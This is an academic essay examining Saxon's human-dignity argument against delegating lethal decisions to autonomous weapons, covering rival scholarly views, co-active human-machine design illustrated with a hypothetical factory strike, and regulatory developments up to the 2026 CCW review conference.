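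Saxon considers trauma more carefully. Autonomous weapons could spare soldiers from choosing when every option is bad, and from the memories that follow. They could also prevent some of the revenge that traumatised soldiers take. Saxon accepts that this might reduce suffering and loss of dignity for soldiers and civilians. But he thinks dignity also includes fulfilling one's human capacities, such as the capacity to reflect on one's actions. He adds in a footnote that painful memories may deter later wars, as Japanese veterans of the Second World War have argued.

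Saxon concludes that, outside extraordinary circumstances, delegating important lethal decisions does too much harm in the long term. He would limit delegation even if the limits amounted to "principled paternalism". This raises the same difficulty as the Wackenheim case, because a soldier who would rather not carry such a decision for the rest of his life could be denied that choice in the name of his own dignity.

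### Lives now and agency later

The hardest objection for Saxon is that accurate machines might save civilians. He accepts in the dissertation's sixth chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, that these machines could comply with the rules on the conduct of hostilities, and he admits in the fourth chapter that leaving decisions to soldiers may sometimes lead to more deaths. He answers with Heyns's view that the right to life is a right to a dignified life, so that dignity must sometimes prevail over life itself.

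Ferl's review of *Fighting Machines* quotes Saxon's statement that "we must choose between different dignities". According to Ferl, the short-term dignity is that of human life, and the long-term one lies in people's humanity and moral agency. Saxon chooses the long-term one. Saved lives are an immediate gain, while a society that stops exercising moral judgement will go on suffering from the loss.

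Suppose that in ten attacks like the one on the factory, officers would kill 50 civilians and software would kill 20. Saxon's choice would mean 30 more deaths, and neither the dissertation's argument nor the passage from the book gives a number at which he would change his mind. The labels are also misleading, because those 30 people would lose every later chance to reason, choose and bear responsibility, which by Saxon's own definition is a long-term loss of dignity too. And Heyns's idea of a dignified life is most natural when the life and the dignity belong to the same person, whereas here the woman next door would die to preserve the commander's dignity.

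Ferl rejects the choice between the dignity of targets and the dignity of operators, which she regards as "two sides of the same coin". Military AI already relies on flawed data with gender and racial biases. Operators who blindly follow its output both wrong the people it selects and give up their own moral agency. She adds that precision is a technical answer to the political problem of how people come to count as legitimate targets. Her argument is convincing for biased systems, but it does not remove the conflict when the software is more accurate, because the woman next door then benefits from the commander's loss of dignity.

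Ferl also objects that soldiers often lack the moral judgement Saxon attributes to them. Saxon's book cites Karl Marlantes, a Vietnam veteran who wrote thoughtfully about killing, but does not account for those who committed atrocities in the same war. She asks whether they too have moral agency. Saxon could say yes, since people can be blamed for bad moral judgements only if they are able to make moral judgements. *Crimes of Dispassion* similarly defends human decisions by arguing that people often fail to show restraint, whereas autonomous weapons are incapable of it. This reply answers Ferl's question, but it does not show that the soldiers' agency is worth 30 lives.

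### Other accounts of what people lose

*Crimes of Dispassion* gives a mechanism for Saxon's fourth premise. Renic and Schwarz take it from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described in 1973 how people lose their inhibitions against violence. Authorisation leads people to follow an authority instead of their own morality, and Renic and Schwarz think software gains such authority because it seems neutral and superior. Routine divides killing into small procedural tasks, which leaves fewer occasions for anyone to ask whether the attack is right. Dehumanisation then affects the killers as well as their victims, because the killers no longer act on their own values.

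Renic and Schwarz support this with two historical examples. In Vietnam, American forces measured success by the number of enemy dead, and the medic Wayne Smith recalled that this rewarded killing and ruined soldiers' values. Barack Obama said that the machinery of the drone programme had become too easy to use and that he had to impose reforms. These examples are better evidence of moral decay than Saxon provides. However, people chose the targets in both cases, so moral decay does not require autonomous weapons, and keeping a human in charge does not prevent it.

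Shany and Shereshevsky identify a different loss, the freedom not to shoot. The law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, held his fire when he saw an enemy soldier running along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell had no legal duty to spare him, and Shany and Shereshevsky would value his freedom to do so even if he had acted on a whim. They consider this freedom part of the human dignity of both the soldier who has it and the enemy who can hope to benefit from it. They allow that if a weapon greatly reduced suffering, that benefit might outweigh the loss of this freedom.

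Shany and Shereshevsky would judge the supervisor with three seconds differently from Saxon. Their test is whether a person has a formal ability to choose, even under heavy pressure. They note that the law holds soldiers criminally responsible for what they do in the chaos of battle, and they think someone who can override an AI recommendation keeps her agency. The supervisor therefore keeps her agency under their test because she can press the button, but loses it under Saxon's because she cannot reason about what she is approving. Saxon's test better explains why a rushed approval seems empty, but it also counts against many hurried decisions that soldiers make without any machine.

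Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, also values the ability to refuse to kill, but he does not base his argument on dignity. A person may have good moral reasons, such as pity, to spare an enemy who has no right to be spared. An autonomous weapon without a supervisor removes the person who could change the decision at the last moment. Leveringhaus treats this as a loss that defenders of the weapons must justify, and he accepts that saving enough lives could justify it.

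Leveringhaus needs no contested definition of dignity, but his conclusion is weaker than Saxon's. In practice the difference may be small, because Saxon also denies that dignity is absolute. Leveringhaus adds that older weapons have already reduced human agency. He doubts that NATO pilots who flew over Kosovo at 15,000 feet and never saw their targets were thinking mainly about the value of human life.

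### Deployment, erosion and moral growth

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon has made a moral choice. Saxton points out that a commander must decide to field even the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that can potentially select and engage targets by itself. Leveringhaus distinguishes the programmer's decision to attack a category of targets from the machine's selection of one target within it. He also argues that people who deploy a weapon knowing it may behave unexpectedly are responsible for that risk. The claim that such people cease to be moral agents is therefore too strong.

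Saxon can still say that releasing a weapon over a wide area is a different decision from judging that attacking a particular factory is worth the danger to nearby houses. The commander is responsible for releasing the weapon, but nobody makes the judgment about the factory. Sometimes, though, the decision to release the weapon includes that judgment. If she releases it only where there are no civilians, then, as Heyns notes, she has settled the questions of distinction and proportionality by her choice of terrain. The third premise therefore holds only for some deployments.

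The fourth premise does not show that any single attack violates dignity, because judgement decays over years and across an institution, and one engagement causes almost none of that decay. In his second proposition, Saxon nevertheless claims that killing by these weapons violates dignity, as though each death were a violation. Gradual erosion could justify limiting how often armed forces delegate such decisions, or requiring commanders to make them regularly. To show that the attack on the factory was itself a violation, Saxon has to rely on the first three premises, which apply only if the attack took a value-based decision away from someone.

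Saxon also treats moral growth inconsistently. When Asaro objected that fixed algorithms prevent it, Saxon replied that the nature of many human beings prevents it too. In a footnote in the same chapter, he even suggests that correctly programmed AI could be more consistently moral and lawful than people. Yet a few pages later, his argument about the living depends on people developing good judgement through experience and reflection. He could reconcile the two positions by saying that many people never grow morally but everyone needs the opportunity. But Asaro could have given the same answer, and if it works for Saxon's operators, Saxon's reply to Asaro on this point fails.

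## Whether dignity can be turned into rules for weapons

A government that accepts Saxon's argument still has to decide which weapons to buy and what its officers may do with them. Critics doubt that the concept of dignity can help with these decisions. Some say that nobody agrees on what dignity means, while others say that it supports opposite conclusions or adds nothing to existing rights and rules. An answer to one of these complaints may not answer the others.

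### Vagueness

In his third chapter, Saxon concedes that ideas of dignity vary dramatically between societies and that lawyers and philosophers may be unable to produce a universally accepted definition. The definitions he collects conflict. Michael Rosen traces dignity to the unconditional moral value of every human being as a moral agent, so an officer who leaves the attack on the munitions factory to software would keep her dignity, although others may fail to respect it. Rhoda Howard thinks dignity is public and collective and depends on social norms, so whether the officer keeps hers would depend on what her society thinks of the practice.

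In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), Amanda Sharkey responds to this ambiguity by advising opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. She accepts that these weapons can offend dignity in several ways, but points out that other weapons and technologies do too. Saxon would find her advice hard to follow because he thinks machines may one day obey the rules of targeting. The most obvious alternative argument, that they cannot obey those rules, would then fail.

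Saxon himself raises the complaint that dignity can support opposite conclusions. A swarm of autonomous weapons might overwhelm an enemy quickly, and a short war might spare both soldiers and civilians. Restricting the swarm for the sake of dignity could then increase the suffering that humanitarian law exists to reduce. He also imagines an armed group mistreating prisoners whom autonomous weapons could rescue faster and more accurately than soldiers could. He admits that concern for dignity would arguably require using the weapons in that case. He replies with his argument about lost judgement, that a commander who normally leaves decisions to machines would not learn to recognise such cases. This is a good reason to keep the exceptions rare, but it gives the commander no way to decide whose dignity comes first when prisoners need rescuing.

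In *Dignity is a useless concept* (2003), Ruth Macklin argued that the term is redundant in medical ethics because it means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. Saxon's definition is open to the same objection. If dignity means only respect for rights and personal autonomy, a lawyer could drop the word without losing any meaning.

In his sixth chapter, Saxon connects his dignity argument to two rights, freedom of thought and freedom of expression. He argues that the right to think must include the ability to work out one's own moral and legal responsibilities, and that officers lose the chance to do this when software makes value-based decisions. Human rights law allows no exceptions to freedom of thought, even in an emergency, and he denies that soldiers could waive it. He grants that national security can justify limits on freedom of expression.

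The appeal to freedom of thought makes Saxon's claim more precise but less plausible. He accepts that fielding these weapons is unlike a law that represses opinions. The officer can still think whatever she likes about the factory, and can say afterwards that the attack was wrong. She has lost an official power, and armies take such powers away whenever they reorganise. Few lawyers would see a violation of free thought here without the wider idea that exercising judgement is part of a person's dignity. Saxon's argument therefore needs the concept of dignity, but it relies on the most disputed part of his definition.

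### Dignity as a starting point

Saxon's general answer to the vagueness objection is that dignity is a guide for people who make and interpret rules, not a rule itself. He counts its flexibility as a strength because lawyers can apply the concept to new circumstances. For example, the treaty rule on precautions addresses "those who plan or decide upon" an attack without saying that they must be human. Saxon observes that the laws of war often use personal pronouns and mention human beings, so they presuppose human decision-makers. He uses dignity to argue that people should keep that role now that machines could take it over.

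Saxon holds other people's arguments to a stricter standard than his own. Human Rights Watch objected that autonomous weapons could not judge a person's intentions or feel compassion. Saxon replied that attackers have no general duty to gauge an enemy's intentions, and that the law requires respect according to objective criteria, not mercy. He accused the organisation of finding obligations that do not exist in law, but a sceptic could accuse him of the same thing. He accepts that nothing in humanitarian law itself forbids a sufficiently capable machine from applying the targeting rules, so the duty to have a human weigh military advantage against civilian harm has to come from dignity. The treaties mention dignity, but they do not connect it with who makes that decision.

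The Martens clause gives Saxon's argument somewhat better support. This 1899 provision protects people in cases that no treaty covers by appealing to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Saxon wants dignity to guide how lawyers read the clause, but he admits that these phrases do not usually outlaw a weapon by themselves.

Thompson Chengeta also defends humanity as a legal standard in *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and Autonomous Weapon Systems (AWS) Debate* (2016). He draws on ubuntu, an African idea that a person is a person through other people. Saxon tries to separate the commander's dignity from that of the people she attacks, which is harder to do if dignity lies in relations between people. Chengeta's approach also shows that the appeal to humanity does not depend on European philosophy alone.

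Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer think opponents of these weapons should rely more on dignity. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* (2019), they warn that better technology could undermine the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. An objection based on dignity would still hold, including Saxon's, which he maintains even for accurate machines. This is a strong reason to base the moral case on dignity, but someone still has to write a rule that an officer or engineer can follow.

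### Saxon's objection to meaningful human control

Many states and campaigners have proposed "meaningful human control" as that rule. Saxon objects that the phrase can be read in too many ways. At a UN meeting in 2015, Israel's delegation noted that even states using the phrase understood it differently. Ireland endorsed it alongside "effective human control", and Poland suggested extending it to "meaningful state control". Saxon asks whether "meaningful" describes the person who exercises control or the result of the attack, and whether a more sophisticated weapon would need less human control. He also objects that the phrase is not a legal standard and has no basis in international law.

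Dignity has at least as many readings as meaningful human control, but it has a firmer legal basis, since it appears in the United Nations Charter and many later treaties. Saxon could also say that he needs dignity only as a starting point, while supporters of meaningful human control want their concept to serve as a test for weapons. This defence is consistent, but it means he has to find a test elsewhere.

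Saxon's test is whether the weapon leaves "complex, value-based decisions" to people. No treaty contains that phrase, and it is open to interpretation. Saxon would let machines fight at close quarters, where he thinks soldiers act mainly on instinct. Yet he says that launching an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise surrender would be unlawful, and he accepts that even human soldiers can find surrender difficult to recognise. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether shooting a man who may be raising his hands is an instinctive act or a value-based decision.

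Saxon's proposal is more practical than either phrase because it concerns design. An inspector can test whether a weapon waits for its operator's answer, what it shows her and how long she has to decide. Saxon says this approach would be consistent with the positions of states that want meaningful human control. His main objection to that phrase seems to be that engineers cannot tell from it what to build.

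### Co-active design

Saxon took the idea of co-active design partly from interviews with Jeffrey Bradshaw and Matthew Johnson of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. Its purpose is teamwork, as opposed to a fixed division of labour in which person and machine work separately. Saxon does not set it out as a procedure, but his chapters imply four steps:

1. Designers divide an attack into tasks and identify those that involve competing values.
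2. They give machines the tasks that machines do better, such as collecting and filtering information, and give people those that require an understanding of context.
3. They enable each side to call on the other. For example, a machine that detects that it is operating outside the conditions it was built for asks for closer supervision.
4. They slow the system down wherever a value-based decision arises, and make sure that somebody is available to make it.

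The fifth and ninth chapters of the dissertation indicate how Saxon would divide the work:

| Mostly for machines | For people, with help from machines |
|---|---|
| Gathering and combining intelligence | Final decisions about precautions |
| Calculating expected damage | Judging proportionality |
| Identifying objects and people as friendly or enemy | Decisions in urban combat |
| Close-quarters combat far from civilians | Security inside prisoner-of-war camps |
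| Distributing food in detention centres | Lethal force in policing |

The fifth chapter lists close-quarters combat without the words "far from civilians", which Saxon adds only in the conclusion. Without that limit, he would be letting machines make some of the hardest decisions in war, such as whom to shoot in a crowded building.

### The factory attack, step by step

Saxon cites five questions that American forces must consider when they estimate harm to civilians. The attack on the munitions factory shows where a co-active system would need a person. The figures here are invented.

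An armed drone circles at a distance while its software processes the first question, whether the target is positively identified. The software compares images with intelligence reports and identifies the building as the factory. An officer checks the evidence. The second question is whether civilians or protected objects are within range of the weapon's effects, and the software marks the row of houses.

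The third question is whether a different weapon or method would reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission. The software lists a large bomb with a 90% chance of stopping production and a small one with a 70% chance. For the fourth question, it estimates that the large bomb would kill 12 civilians and the small one four. Choosing the small bomb would spare eight people and lower the chance of success by 20 percentage points. No calculation shows whether that tradeoff is right, so in Saxon's design the software stops here and waits for the officer to decide.

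Suppose she chooses the small bomb. She must still answer the fifth question, whether four deaths would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and whether a more senior commander should decide. She may think the attack justified if shells from this factory will reach the front tomorrow, but may not if the enemy has a year's supply in store. She takes ten minutes and approves the attack.

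Before the drone fires, its sensors detect people gathering outside the houses, and the estimated death toll rises from four to 15. The officer did not approve an attack expected to kill that many people, so a co-active system would hold its fire and return the decision to her. Saxon shows why this matters with a story about President Clinton. After ordering cruise missiles fired at an intelligence headquarters in Baghdad, Clinton was aghast to learn that they carried no cameras and that nobody could turn them back.

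The lawyer William Boothby suggests that planners can sometimes settle such questions before a mission. Saxon agrees when the area is relatively depopulated or exclusively military, but replies that elsewhere nobody can foresee every change in a battle. The example of the crowd outside the houses supports his point, though a planner could also have told the drone to abandon the attack if the estimate passed five deaths. That instruction would contain a human value judgement, and the drone could follow it without pausing. Saxon's design is needed most when the new facts might justify going ahead, because an automatic retreat could then mean abandoning a justified attack.

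The procedure also depends on having ten minutes. Saxon admits in his conclusion that each increase in speed reduces the benefits of co-active design.

### Capture or kill

Saxon comes closest to an exception when he discusses whether soldiers must capture an enemy if they can. Humanitarian law has traditionally let them kill an enemy combatant who has not surrendered, even when capture is possible. In 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross issued guidance proposing a stricter standard, that force must not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose. Military lawyers objected that this imported human rights law into war. A 2003 NATO policy had also denied any duty to use non-lethal force where lethal force was authorised.

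Autonomous weapons could change this dispute, because a machine can approach an armed man without putting a soldier in danger. Saxon concludes that if the stricter standard became customary law, the law would require autonomous weapons in order to increase the chances of capture. He makes a similar point about policing. An officer may have to shoot a suspect who is about to kill her, but if the suspect faces only a machine, killing him is unnecessary unless he endangers someone nearby.

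Saxon still opposes letting machines regularly choose between capture and killing. He thinks the harm to freedom of thought and dignity would usually outweigh the benefit to the right to life. Co-active design removes much of this conflict. A robot could approach the sergeant guarding the factory while a soldier at a safe distance decides whether it may fire. The robot does not need to protect itself, so it can usually wait for an answer. Waiting for a human decision would then lead to few deaths, unless the sergeant was threatening someone else or the enemy had cut the robot's communications.

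### Regulation or a ban

These distinctions lead to regulating autonomous weapons rather than banning them entirely, which is consistent with Saxon's view that the weapons do not in themselves undermine dignity. But Chapter 5 of the dissertation ends by advising armed forces not to field "fully autonomous weapons". This advice fits his view only if "fully autonomous" refers to weapons that leave people no room to make value-based decisions, a narrower category than the American definition covers.

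Saxon would enforce his design requirement through the legal reviews that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. Reviewers would start when a weapon was still a concept, insist on a co-active design, and continue through testing and purchase, with regular checks after deployment. This would put dignity into practice without asking reviewers to define it. But each state reviews its own weapons, and by 2006 only nine states had told the Red Cross that they had a review procedure.

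States also have a reason to avoid the requirement, because a force that pauses to deliberate may lose to one that does not. Saxon predicts that pressure for faster weapons will work against teamwork between people and machines. Ferl suggests in her review of his book that international regulation may be more urgent than he allows. The competition for speed supports her view, since one state's rules do not bind its opponents.

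Existing policies do part of what Saxon wants, mostly without relying on dignity. The Pentagon's 2012 directive required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the January 2023 revision kept that standard. Saxon criticises this phrase for the same reasons he criticises "meaningful human control". The phrase lets the military decide what level is appropriate, and it does not guarantee that a person will judge each value-based question.

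In 2021 the Red Cross went further and called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended human supervision and limits on targets, duration and area. It based the ban on targeting people partly on ethical concern for humanity, which is close to the arguments of Asaro and Heyns. That ban would cover the machines Saxon would allow in close-quarters combat. Saxon and the Red Cross would largely agree about the factory, because the Red Cross also suggested using autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present.

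States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They can add protocols on particular weapons to this treaty, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons. None mentions dignity, but one says that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. This principle overlaps with Saxon's concern for responsibility, but a state could satisfy it by holding a commander answerable for a decision she had no time to consider.

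Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, described the convention's November 2026 review conference as a chance to discuss what could form the basis of a future instrument. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a notice from the international campaign Stop Killer Robots. The conference did not agree to negotiate a new protocol. On 20 November it decided that an expert group would continue drafting rules until 2028, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). It left the group to recommend whether the text should bind states. The talks have so far produced no binding protocol that would require a weapon to wait while an officer decides about the factory.
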